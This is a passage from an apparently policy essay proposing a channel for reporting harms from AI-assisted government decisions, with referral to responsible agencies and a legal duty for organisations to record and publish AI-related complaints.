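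The channel would also need somewhere to send the rest. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a single place to report oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and it passes each report to the responsible agency. An AI channel could do the same and give each person a case number. This would cost much less than an investigation. It would also be better than California's arrangement, in which people can't know whether anyone will read what they send. The earlier research on repeat reporting suggests that people who expect no response are less likely to report.

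A government channel would still miss most complaints. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and only 10 per cent told a public authority. The woman would probably start with the benefits agency too. A law could require organisations that use AI for such decisions to record which complaints involved it, publish the totals and pass serious cases to a regulator. The regulator would have to check some of the files itself, since an agency could keep its totals low by blaming the AI's mistakes on staff.
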